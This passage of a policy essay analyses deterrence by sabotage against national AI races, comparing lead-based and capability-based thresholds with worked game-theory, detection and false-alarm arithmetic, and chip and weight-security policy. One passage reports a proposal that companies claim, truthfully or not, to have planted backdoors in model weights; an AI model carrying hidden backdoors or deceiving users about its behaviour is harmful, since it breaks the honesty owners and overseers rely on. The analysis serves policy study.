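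The pace of progress may have increased again. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged the best closed ones by four months, or eight points. This compares open and closed models rather than countries, but eight points in four months implies 24 points a year. Mowshowitz said that "the months are denser now", though he thought Kimi K3 had narrowed the gap as measured in months.

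A recursion would make the problem much worse. Hendrycks and colleagues use a tenfold speedup as their cautious case. Suppose A is six months ahead when it begins a recursion at that pace, and B continues at the old pace until it reaches the same point and begins its own.

| Months since A began | A's lead, in months of old-pace research | Months since A was where B is now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
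| 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 4 | 42 | 6 |
| 6 | 60 | 6 |

By the time B starts its own recursive self-improvement, A is ahead by progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. But the usual measure of the lead, how long ago A was at B's present level, is still six months.

The alternative is a forward-looking measure, the time B will need to reach A's present position. At the end of the table, this is six months if B can start a recursion as fast as A's, and five years if it cannot. A state that fears domination should prefer this measure, but it is a forecast and could be wrong. In July scaling01 put the backward-looking gap on the ECI trend at about six months. It estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview 11 months after its launch, with a plausible range of roughly nine to 14 months.

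### When a lead becomes decisive

However B measures the lead, it also needs to know how large a lead it can survive. Nuclear weapons are the main reason to think a state could survive a large one. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of its enemy's submarines and mobile launchers at once, cut them off from command, or shoot down whatever they fired. It would also have to be nearly certain of success before attacking, because it could lose its own cities if it failed.

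The arithmetic favours the defender. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the attempts are independent, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. For a 95% chance of destroying them all, it needs a success rate of about 99.95% against each.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that several technologies could remove this protection. Sensors might reveal submarines, AI might locate every mobile launcher, and missile defences might stop a retaliatory strike. AI-generated deceptions might also leave a government unsure whether it was under attack. The arithmetic above would not apply to some of these, because the attempts would not be independent. For example, a method that finds one submarine may find them all.

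The list is speculative, and the same paper gives a reason to doubt it. It notes that America's Strategic Defense Initiative, a Cold War programme to intercept nuclear missiles, failed to produce an impermeable shield despite heavy spending. The authors would answer that superintelligence speeds up all military research. But a missile shield also needs factories, launch sites and tests, and rivals would have time to notice them and build more warheads or decoys. A five-year lead in research might therefore become a much shorter lead in deployed weapons.

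They also describe a lesser danger, "subnuclear dominance". A state might gain a cyberweapon that could destroy a rival's infrastructure, or drones that no army could resist, and use them to get its way while nuclear deterrence remained intact. This seems easier to achieve than disarming a nuclear power, though a victim with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them if the attack was severe enough. How large a lead must be to become decisive therefore depends on the rival. A six-month lead might be decisive against a country without nuclear weapons but bearable for China.

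A government can measure an eight-month lead quite accurately and still be guessing when it says that a 12-month lead would be too long, because no benchmark establishes where that threshold should be.

### What tests can establish about a capability

A capability threshold avoids the question of when a lead becomes decisive, but it requires knowing what a particular system can do. For a skill such as hacking, testers can set the system tasks and count how many it completes. Success shows that the system has the skill, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because testers rarely have the time or money to get the best out of a model and developers can improve it later. In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis points out that further training, and software that lets a model act as an agent, can extend its abilities in ways its developers did not foresee. A system that tests below the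 threshold could therefore exceed it a few months later without anyone building a new model.

Full automation of AI research is harder to test for, because it depends partly on how a laboratory operates. A model might be able to do all the research even though its developers still choose the experiments and check the results. Someone has to look at how the research is being done to find out whether a recursion is under way.

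In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, it covers only one company, and people supervised the work that Claude led. Still, it is one of the few published indicators that bear directly on the recursion line. If the trend is roughly right, an intelligence report on such a company would be badly out of date within six months.

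AI's share of the work also has little effect on research speed until that share is high. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at the old pace, with neither able to start until the other has finished. Research then speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), which is only 1.35 at 26% but ten at 90%. The tenfold pace that worries Hendrycks and colleagues could therefore arrive while people still did a tenth of the work, before a threshold set at full automation was reached.

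METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made a related criticism of the risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR (2026) thought the report had overlooked the chance that AI research would accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. It also found the company's survey of its own staff unconvincing, since the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are poor at judging how much AI speeds up their work. METR examined Anthropic's case in some detail and still did not think the evidence supported the company's conclusion. In October 2026, METR independently assessed how much research at Anthropic had accelerated, and tilmanr and Schaeffer cite this assessment as one reason they now expect faster progress.

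### What a foreign government can see

A foreign intelligence service would usually have much less information. It can test a rival's model after release, and run an open-weight model on its own machines. Before release, it has to rely on evidence from chip purchases, data centres and electricity use, and on whatever its spies can steal. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies would be easy, because an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging service Slack would be enough to get in.

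In an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that such evidence would be good enough. Evidence from chips and data centres can make a rival's progress look greater or smaller than it is. China might stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, and Washington might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. Or China might find a better algorithm, which satellites cannot detect. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 needed much less infrastructure than comparable American models, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

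Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and that there are too many laboratories, some spread over several sites, for one intelligence service to watch. He expects American agencies to have the harder job, because Chinese firms work closely with a state that is very good at surveillance. Spying is also dangerous in itself, since a break-in that reveals a rival's progress can be used to steal its methods. Each side has reason to hide its progress and might spread false information to look less advanced. If both sides know their intelligence is poor, either might strike early for fear that the other is about to.

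Abecassis objects more to the line itself. AI speeds up research gradually, so a state developing it can approach full automation without ever taking a step that plainly justifies an attack. A company that builds a better programming model has probably also built a better AI researcher, even if unintentionally, so it is hard to prohibit one and permit the other. He also considers it circular to propose obtaining inspections by threatening sabotage, because the threat is credible only if the deterring state can already see a violation.

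Hendrycks and Khoja repeat that an ambiguous line can deter, as American threats over cyberattacks seem to have done. They add that states can clarify what they mean in continuing talks and can use mild sabotage to signal to a rival that it has gone too far. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but consider this a problem with racing to superintelligence rather than with MAIM. Even without an agreed system of threats, they say, frightened states would be tempted to attack on bad intelligence.

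An ambiguous line is a good answer to the complaint that progress is gradual, but not to the complaint that it is hidden. Everyone would notice if a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, however vague the threat of retaliation had been. A recursion, however, could run for weeks inside a data centre that looked the same as before. An ambiguous line can deter a state that expects to be caught near it, but it does little to deter one that expects to go undetected.

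### Two measurements or many

The objections do not apply equally to the two thresholds. The generality of progress is mostly a problem for a capability threshold, which has to separate dangerous research from useful programming. It makes a lead easier to measure, because a single index can summarise many skills. Unexpected improvements after training also matter less for a lead threshold if both sides learn the same techniques, because the gap stays roughly the same.

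Secrecy is especially awkward for a lead threshold because B has to measure both A's best project and its own. B may misjudge even its own position, since its companies might conceal unreleased models from the government, and officials who favour an attack have a motive to understate what their side has. Suppose A's true lead is eight months and the limit is 12. If B knows its own position exactly and its estimate of A's has a typical error (a standard deviation) of three months, B will wrongly find A over the limit about 9% of the time. If its estimate of its own position is equally uncertain, the figure rises to about 17%.

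A has a similar problem. It can test its own systems to see whether they are near a capability line, but it cannot know the size of its lead without good intelligence on B. Under a lead threshold, A could provoke an attack while believing it was well within the limit.

A capability threshold is harder to monitor when there are more projects, because B has to watch even those that are clearly behind the leader. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading AI companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China. If B's method wrongly flags 10% of harmless projects and the errors are independent, B has a 27% chance of at least one false alarm when watching three harmless projects and a 92% chance when watching 24.

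### How many alarms would be true

Even a fairly accurate indicator produces mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose B conducts 1,000 reviews, possibly including repeat reviews of the same project, and 5% of them involve a project over the capability line. B's indicator correctly flags 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Over the line | Under the line | Total |
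|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 alarms, 45 are true, or about 32%. An official who heard only that the indicator was "90% accurate" might order an attack believing it was probably justified, and would be wrong about two times in three. The result depends heavily on how common dangerous projects are. If half the cases were over the line, 90% of alarms would be true. The same indicator therefore becomes more reliable as AI advances and more projects cross the line, although by then failing to act against a dangerous project would also do more harm.

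Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few dangerous projects. If an indicator flagged 1% of harmless projects instead of 10%, about 83% of its alarms would be true. If it caught every dangerous project but still flagged 10% of harmless ones, only about 34% would be true. Agencies under pressure never to miss a threat tend to focus on catching more dangerous projects. Adding a second, independent indicator may be the easiest way to reduce false alarms.

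In the two-period example, a free attack was worthwhile when the risk of disaster exceeded 25%. If only projects over the line are dangerous and 32% of alarms are true, a project over the line would have to carry about a 78% risk of disaster for an alarm alone to justify attacking. Someone with Yudkowsky's view of the danger would accept that the risk is that high. For most others, an alarm of this quality is a reason to spy harder or demand an inspection, and Hendrycks and Khoja's ladder of escalating measures leaves room for both. But these steps take time, and a fast recursion might not leave enough.

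## Working out the effect on racing

Supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will deter states from racing toward dangerous AI, so that states will rarely have to carry it out. Whether they are right depends on why states would race without the threat and on what would trigger sabotage.

### The race without a threat

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of racing teams that cut safety. They studied how the teams' research ability, hostility to each other and uncertainty affect their precautions, and so the chance of a disaster. In a 2025 RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon point out that this model leaves out the teams' reasons for investing in the race. They instead model when two countries would choose to race at all.

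Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner receives a payoff of *A* and the other country a smaller payoff of *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Any acceleration also reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, which accounts for catastrophes such as loss of control or a war between great powers.

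A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline therefore has an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and a cost of *c*. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the cost is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which each does best by matching the other.

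For example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.25, which makes the gain 2.

| | Payoffs if the cost is 1 | Payoffs if the cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither accelerates** | 6 each | 6 each |
| **One accelerates** | 7 for the accelerator, 3 for the other | 5 for the accelerator, 1 for the other |
| **Both accelerate** | 5 each | 3 each |

At a cost of 3, neither country wants to be the first to accelerate. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same at either cost, because it will suffer the catastrophe anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by comparing the AGI race with a nuclear stand-off. A state considering a nuclear first strike risks retaliation, so the worse a nuclear war would be, the more the state must stand to gain to justify striking. A state considering whether to deploy AGI can't count on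 avoiding disaster by waiting, because its rival may deploy anyway, so expecting a worse disaster doesn't make it more cautious. A threat of sabotage could deter racing as retaliation deters a first strike, because the sabotage would hit the state that raced.

The value of winning matters as much as the danger. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would still protect a state whose rival had AGI, so states have less reason to take extreme measures to be first. In the example, if winning were worth only 5, the gain from accelerating alone would fall to 0.75, and a loss of 1 would be enough to end the prisoner's dilemma.

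Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. Each country can then keep to the baseline on the understanding that if the other ever accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. In the example with a cost of 1, keeping this bargain is worth 6. A country that breaks it gets 7 if AGI arrives in that round and 5 if it doesn't, because the rival then joins in. Breaking the bargain pays if AGI has more than an even chance of arriving before the rival can respond. (This leaves out the income from lesser AI along the way, which the full model includes.)

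Two countries could therefore restrain each other for years just by threatening to race, but that threat could stop working when AGI is close. Sabotage is a more useful threat at that stage because it can stop a racing country rather than just compete with it. Either threat requires each country to know what the other is doing, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly.

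Sabotage can also contribute to the rivalry. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China in a series of games. In the first, cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both do so. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Only the last extension, in which dangers such as misalignment and misuse accumulate for both countries, could create conditions for cooperation.

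The sabotage in Root's first game gives neither side a reason to slow down, because it happens whether or not a country races. A threshold is meant to fix this by making sabotage depend on what the other side has done.

### The same race under each threshold

A smaller game is enough to compare the two thresholds. Each state either holds, staying below the dangerous level of capability, or races past it. If both hold, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the same ranking to show how advocates of racing see the situation, and they caution against reading much into the exact numbers.

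Now add sabotage, which takes 3 from its target. A holder who stops a lone racer ends with 1.5, after paying for the operation.

| | No threat | Lead threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold** | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| **One races** | Racer 4, holder 1 | Racer 1, holder 1.5 | Racer 1, holder 1.5 |
| **Both race** | 2 each | 2 each | −1 each |
| **Stable outcomes** | Both race | Both hold, or both race | Both hold |

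Under a lead threshold, a state is sabotaged only if it races alone. Racing alone now brings 1 instead of 4, so a state whose rival is holding should hold too. But if the rival is already racing, racing too brings 2 and holding brings only 1.5. Mutual racing is therefore also stable, and the rule does not prevent a race in which neither side pulls ahead.

Under a capability threshold, if both sides race, they sabotage each other and each ends with a payoff of −1. Each side then does better by holding, whatever its rival does, so the only stable outcome is for both to hold.

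This assumes that two states that have both broken the rule will punish each other. They have an obvious reason not to, since each keeps a payoff of 2 if neither attacks. If neither punishes the other, perhaps by unspoken agreement, the capability threshold produces the same results as the lead threshold. A third state that was holding would have less reason to spare them, but it would need the means to disrupt projects in both the United States and China.

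Even a lead threshold could discourage racing if neither state has started. A state that puts the chance of its rival racing at *z* has an expected payoff of 3 − 1.5*z* from holding and 1 + *z* from racing, so it should hold unless *z* is above 80%. Without the threat of preventive action, it should race whatever it expects its rival to do.

Each government's beliefs about the other therefore matter a great deal. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. They also quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is unlikely to have lowered Beijing's estimate of *z*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against an opponent certain to race, but they think such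 certainty implausible, partly because a state's own choices affect whether its opponent races.

Much like a shared fear of catastrophe in RAND's model, a lead threshold turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game but doesn't get the two states out of a race they are already in. It would therefore add little if Washington and Beijing already agreed that racing was too dangerous to be worth winning. A capability threshold would still help in that case, because it could make them stop even if each expected the other to race.

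Both thresholds deter racing only if sabotage hurts the racer enough and the holder can carry it out without too much harm to itself. Sabotage has to reduce a lone racer's payoff by more than 1, since otherwise racing alone is still better than holding. The holder gains only 0.5 by acting, so it won't act if it expects retaliation to do more than 0.5 in extra damage, and a rival that knows this will race.

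### Dashing and hiding

The game so far assumes that the holder always notices the racer in time. Suppose instead that the holder both sees the race and stops it with probability *q*. A lone racer then has an expected payoff of 4 − 3*q*, which is less than the 3 it would get by holding only if *q* is above one third. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise makes stability depend on both seeing the race and stopping it.

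Deterrence can work even with quite poor intelligence. Suppose the holder also sabotages an innocent rival by mistake with probability *f*. Holding is then worth 3 − 3*f*, and the threat works if *q* − *f* is above one third. An indicator that catches 90% of racers and wrongly flags 10% of holders easily meets this condition, even though most of its alarms are false when racers are rare. But a sensible government might refuse to attack on such an alarm. If its rival knows this, *q* is much lower than the indicator's detection rate suggests.

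A racer can also try to be quick. Suppose that in each week of a race past the threshold, the deterring state has a 10% chance of detecting the project and stopping it. A race that takes half a year has a 94% chance of being sabotaged. One that takes three weeks has only a 27% chance, which makes it worth trying in this game. The break-even point is just under four weeks.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, argues that MAIM's threat of attack probably won't deter AI progress, especially if one side can race to superintelligence first.

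A lead threshold makes it especially tempting to dash past the limit. A lead of six months is within the limit, and a lead of five years might leave the rival unable to do anything about it. In between, the rival has reason to attack and can still succeed, so a leader that is going to exceed the limit at all should get through this range as fast as it can. Even a leader pushed over the limit by its rival's stumble would have to decide whether to slow down or speed up.

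A capability threshold also has a dangerous range, which runs from the threshold to the point where the project can protect itself, but it lets the deterring state act earlier. Suppose A is six months ahead of B, the deterring state, when A begins a recursion at ten times its old pace. Under a capability threshold set at recursion, B can act at once. Under a lead threshold of one year, B has to wait about 20 days for the gap to grow from six months to 12. If B's efforts would have a 10% chance of success each week, B gives up roughly a one-in-four chance of stopping A by waiting.

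The other way to avoid sabotage is to hide progress. Under a lead threshold, the leader has a reason to hold back its best models and publish less, so that its lead looks smaller than it is. But a rival that knows this may assume the worst about anything it cannot see. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that the mere perception that an adversary is months from AGI could be destabilising, because rivals will act on rumour. A capability threshold gives any project near the threshold the same motive for secrecy, but a project well below it has no such reason to hide its results, even if it leads the world.

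A lead threshold does not restrain the state that is behind. A state eight months behind can drop every precaution and work as fast as it likes without approaching the threshold, since all of its progress narrows the gap. It may well want to do so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how foreign governments might react if they thought the United States was about to gain overwhelming power through AI. They might start a preventive war, or they might develop AI more and more recklessly to keep pace. In the second case, a lead threshold would leave the more reckless of the two projects unrestrained.

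### Stopping just short of the line

Under a capability threshold, every state can advance to just below it, and an ambitious one will want to wait there, ready to cross. If the threshold is recursion, that means having the chips installed, the research agents tested, and people still in charge of a few steps that they could hand over to the agents in an afternoon. Some states have done something similar with nuclear weapons, mastering most of the technology but stopping short of a bomb.

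This kind of preparation shortens the time a state needs to cross the dangerous range. With a 10% chance of detection and sabotage each week, a state that needs half a year to cross should stay where it is, but one that needs only a week has a 90% chance of getting through. Two states waiting at the threshold would each know that the other could cross quickly, and either might then cross pre-emptively for fear that its rival was about to.

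The deterring state could respond by setting the line earlier, so that a project that reaches it still has months of work to do. It could also watch for preparations, such as an unusual concentration of chips. But states will prepare up to any line, and many preparations for automated research are the same as those for ordinary software work.

States waiting at the line could still use systems just below it for medicine and industry, and a state that can get most of what it wants without racing has more reason to hold. If these benefits raised the payoff for mutual holding from 3 to 3.5, sabotage would need to reduce a lone racer's payoff by only 0.5 to deter it.

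Sarah Kreps objects to waiting of any kind. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. On this view, a faster and more open race could be more stable because everyone would learn sooner what AGI can do. A successful capability threshold would prolong that period of uncertainty.

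Miles Brundage argues the opposite in the same volume. He thinks competition is already making companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. He and Kreps disagree partly about which mistake is more likely, a government misjudging its rival or a developer misjudging its own system. Kreps's case also depends on openness, but states racing under threat of sabotage have strong reasons to be secretive.

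### Who is likely to attack

In models of racing, the likely attacker is usually the side that is behind. Burdette and Demelash (2025) question this in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They assume that rapid progress toward AGI continues and ask whether this could tempt states into war, either to secure AGI's advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival.

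Their framework has four variables. The first is the shift in power that leaders expect, including how fast it will happen and how long it will last. The second and third are the effectiveness and the cost of the available ways to prevent it. The fourth is how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands without fighting. The two-period example varied the size of the shift and the cost of war. It assumed the worst about the fourth variable, since A always used its new strength against B.

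In *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark (2025) quotes the conclusion that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. This is especially so if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up.

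A RAND exercise offers some evidence that such beliefs affect policy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes discussions in which participants had to recommend a US government response to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Recommendations in an exercise are weak evidence of what a president would order, but they suggest that two governments with the same intelligence reports could respond very differently.

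Burdette and Demelash use three scenarios to examine how these pressures might lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings. Nobody has ever had a monopoly on AGI, so these are judgements based on how states have responded to other shifts in power. Estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict vary dramatically, according to Patell and Guest, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and an article by Burdette and others at the low end.

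The four variables suggest why a monopolist might be more likely to attack than a laggard. Before anyone has AGI, a laggard would risk war with a strong rival over a technology that might disappoint. Once a state has AGI, it knows what the technology is worth and what it would lose if a rival caught up. AGI might also give it better cyberweapons, which would make sabotage more effective and retaliation less frightening. Delaney likewise thinks a state with a large enough lead could use that lead to interfere with its adversaries' AI development.

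A lead threshold is awkward when the leading state wants to protect a monopoly, because the follower acts when the gap becomes too large and the leader acts when it becomes too small. Suppose B will attack if A's lead exceeds 12 months, and A, which already has AGI, will attack if its lead falls below three months. B's threshold gives A a reason to let B catch up, but A will attack if B gets too close. They are safe from each other only while the lead stays between three and 12 months, and recursive self-improvement at ten times the old pace would cross that range in a month.

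An attack by the leader also widens the gap. If A is eight months ahead and sabotages B's project, setting it back by six, A's lead grows to 14 months and crosses B's threshold without any further progress by A. B should make clear in advance that a lead gained this way counts. Otherwise A may think it can stop B's project without breaking B's rule. The warning will deter A only if B can still hurt A after the attack.

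A capability threshold deals with the problem earlier, because B should act when A reaches the dangerous level, before A has any monopoly to protect. If B fails to stop A at that point, the rule offers B little further protection. A might adopt a capability threshold of its own and announce that no other project may reach the level it has already passed. Even if A's warnings about dangerous AI were sincere, the effect on B would be the same as that of an open attempt to keep the monopoly.

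### Slowing both sides

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that carefully designed deterrence could be a real alternative to racing, along with cooperation. If each state expects sabotage when it pushes ahead, it gains less from speed, so both slow down. They are cautious about how long this would last, because the threats could escalate into war and the arrangement would become unstable if AI projects became hard to sabotage.

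The claim that deterrence slows both sides fits a capability threshold better than a lead threshold. A lead threshold limits how far the leader can get ahead of the laggard, so in the long run the leader can go no faster than the laggard. But neither side has to slow down if the laggard is reckless. Under this rule, China's choices would largely determine how fast the United States could go, and American companies would have to slow down if a chip shortage slowed China.

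If MIRI is right that sabotage only delays a project, the deterring state has to keep repeating it. Suppose a project is a year from a capability threshold, and each successful act of sabotage sets it back six months. To keep the project below the threshold for five years, the deterring state has to succeed eight times. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that all eight succeed is about one in six. The developing state would also learn from each attack, so later attempts would probably be harder. Physical destruction might cause longer delays, but the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

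Sabotage that only causes delay can still deter racing. A company that expects to lose six months each time it approaches the threshold may decide that the attempt isn't worth the money, and in the small game, sabotage needs to reduce a lone racer's payoff by just over 1 to deter it. But if winning would bring permanent dominance, six months matters little, and a determined state will keep trying. If both sides use the delay to build better defences, the next attempt will be harder to stop.

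Fear of war and fear of racing can lead to opposite advice about defences. Burdette and Demelash recommend making preventive attacks more costly and, as Clark reports, suggest dispersing and hardening data centres so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. This makes sense for a government that wants to prevent an attack. But if hardening cuts the damage from sabotage in the small game from 3 to less than 1, racing becomes the better choice again under either threshold. In a chapter included by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that an AI industry has so many weak points that protecting only some of them may achieve little, since the attacker can choose the others. Full protection would be expensive and would slow the work down. Sabotage may therefore remain possible for some time, though a state that expects AGI to bring dominance has good reason to pay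 for the defences.

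## Working out the effect on sharing models, chips and benefits

Under a lead threshold, a leader can make an attack less likely by helping its rival catch up, for example by publishing its models, selling chips or inviting the rival into a joint project. Under a capability threshold, the same steps are dangerous because they can bring more projects to the level at which everyone should stop.

### Releasing models on a schedule

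Suppose A's models are 12 months ahead of B's, and B threatens to attack over any lead of more than nine months. A could respond by publishing the weights of each model six months after finishing it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run a copy. On the first day, A releases everything more than six months old, which cuts the gap from 12 months to six. After that, B can download what A had six months earlier, so A's lead in models stays near six months even if B's own laboratories make no progress.

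A keeps its lead in computing power, so it can still run more copies of a released model than B can, and it has newer models that B lacks. B also depends on A to keep releasing models. A cannot recall released weights, but it can stop releasing new ones as soon as it thinks a short lead would be decisive.

Six months is also too long a delay if research speeds up. During a recursion at ten times the old pace, a six-month-old model is behind by as much research as used to take five years. If B measures the lead in research done, A has to publish each model within about 27 days to keep the lead under nine months of research at the old pace.

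A worse problem arises if one of the models is over the capability line. Say A finishes such a model in January and publishes it in July. The release reassures B about the lead, but under a capability threshold B should have acted in January, when only A had crossed the line. In July B also crosses it if it runs the model, and bombing A's data centres in August would not remove the published copies. If B publishes its models instead, the gap stays the same and third parties still get them.

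The number of actors who could cross the threshold after a model is released depends on which capability the threshold covers. A copy of the model may be enough for mass-casualty misuse, but automating AI research also takes a great many chips, so only a few states or companies could do it.

A might try to satisfy both thresholds by publishing everything below the capability line and nothing above it. B could then reach the line by downloading A's models, but would have to go further on its own. If B makes no progress, A will have a nine-month lead nine months after crossing the line. If A's research moves at ten times the old pace, it will gain that lead in 27 days, even if it publishes all its permitted models at once. A then has to stop work, publish a dangerous model or risk an attack.

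A joint project would narrow the gap between the two states without adding a second project that could cross the capability threshold. Both states would have access to the same systems, and there would be only one project to watch. But it would do little to reassure other states, and if the partners fell out, each could leave with a copy of the model and the skill to continue developing it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an international consortium, a "CERN for AI", as a variant of the strategy of building one dominant project, but note that policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national effort.

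### Guarding the weights

If B can steal A's newest model whenever it likes, A never has much of a lead in models. Delaney points out, however, that China might lack the computing power to compete even with the same models as the United States. Strong security prevents theft and keeps dangerous models from spreading, but it also lets A's lead grow and stops B from seeing how large it is.

Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not pursue security level 5. This level, the highest on a scale developed at RAND, means protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. He argues that with weaker security, each side could see more of the other's projects and carry out more effective cyberattacks, so it would be less likely to resort to missiles.

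One objection is that weak security also helps criminals and terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues respond by proposing a middle level of protection, strong enough to stop well-funded terrorist organisations and insiders who want to leak a model on principle, but not the best foreign spies. They think that keeping out a superpower could take years and would mean driving away Chinese nationals, who make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. They also think it may be far worse for a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction to become public than for a rival superpower to steal it. A model can't be withdrawn once it is public, and terrorists are much more likely than governments to use a bioweapon.

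This middle level will probably not last. The same paper warns that AI could give small groups the ability to carry out attacks that only great powers could once manage. If so, security that stops criminals but not states will become harder to design. Once a model is stolen, its security also depends on the thief. If American companies can keep terrorists out but a Chinese laboratory holding the same weights cannot, terrorists will go to the Chinese laboratory.

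Another suggestion in the paper would make theft less useful for keeping the balance. Companies could claim, truthfully or not, to have put backdoors in their weights, so that a thief could not trust a stolen model. China would presumably hesitate to use such a model in its military and be less confident that theft had closed the gap.

A could let B inspect its data centres while still guarding its model weights closely. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was complying, though they call this speculative. Inspection would suit a capability threshold well, because B could check for dangerous work without acquiring the means to copy it. Under a lead threshold, B would learn how far behind it was but would get no help catching up. If A wants B to have its models, handing them over under agreed safeguards is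 safer than leaving them badly guarded, although an American president might struggle to justify this to Congress.

### Balance and nonproliferation in MAIM

The MAIM proposal contains this conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a monopoly on advanced AI and would accept several responsible states holding models that could serve as weapons. They write that superpowers should compete in chip production and drones "rather than try to be the only state with capable AIs". Yet they also support export controls on chips and better protection for model weights, both of which could leave China further behind.

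They answer that these measures target rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. This is mostly true for model weights, since the security they recommend would still allow a superpower to steal them. They also propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models as good as an expert virologist. The ban depends only on what a model can do, so it is a capability threshold for publication. It would apply to American and Chinese companies alike and wouldn't stop either government from building such a model.

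The answer is weaker for chips. Some of their proposals would track chips, whoever owns them. They compare this to America wanting Russia to keep track of its nuclear material, and hope China will come to guard its own AI chips in the same way, which assumes that China has some. But their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that diverts chips to China, which is neither a terrorist group nor a small pariah state. They also criticise people who would sell chips to adversaries, and worry about losing the West's "decisive AI chip advantage".

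The size of the sales that a chip control permits helps show whom it is meant to stop. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips can run a model as large as DeepSeek's R1, so a policy against terrorists should focus on small, unrecorded sales and has little reason to forbid a large, well-documented sale to a major Chinese company. A policy meant to hold China back should focus on large sales instead, because a few servers will not let China catch up.

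Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend increasingly on how many chips it has, and during a recursion a large lead in chips could quickly become a large lead in models. Both points weaken a reply they could make, that a lead in chips is tolerable as long as it does not become a monopoly on advanced AI.

### American controls on chips

The United States has restricted chip sales to China for years, and its policy has shifted between relative and absolute rules. An export rule sets the smallest lead the United States will accept, whereas B's lead threshold sets the largest lead B will tolerate. With China as B, both can hold only if the smallest lead the United States will accept is below the largest China will tolerate.

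Until 2022, according to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), the United States blocked sales that had a likely military use or would weaken its advantage in commercial technologies with possible military applications. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called this a "sliding scale" that kept the country only a couple of generations ahead. The rule was relative, so the best chip China could buy improved whenever America's did.

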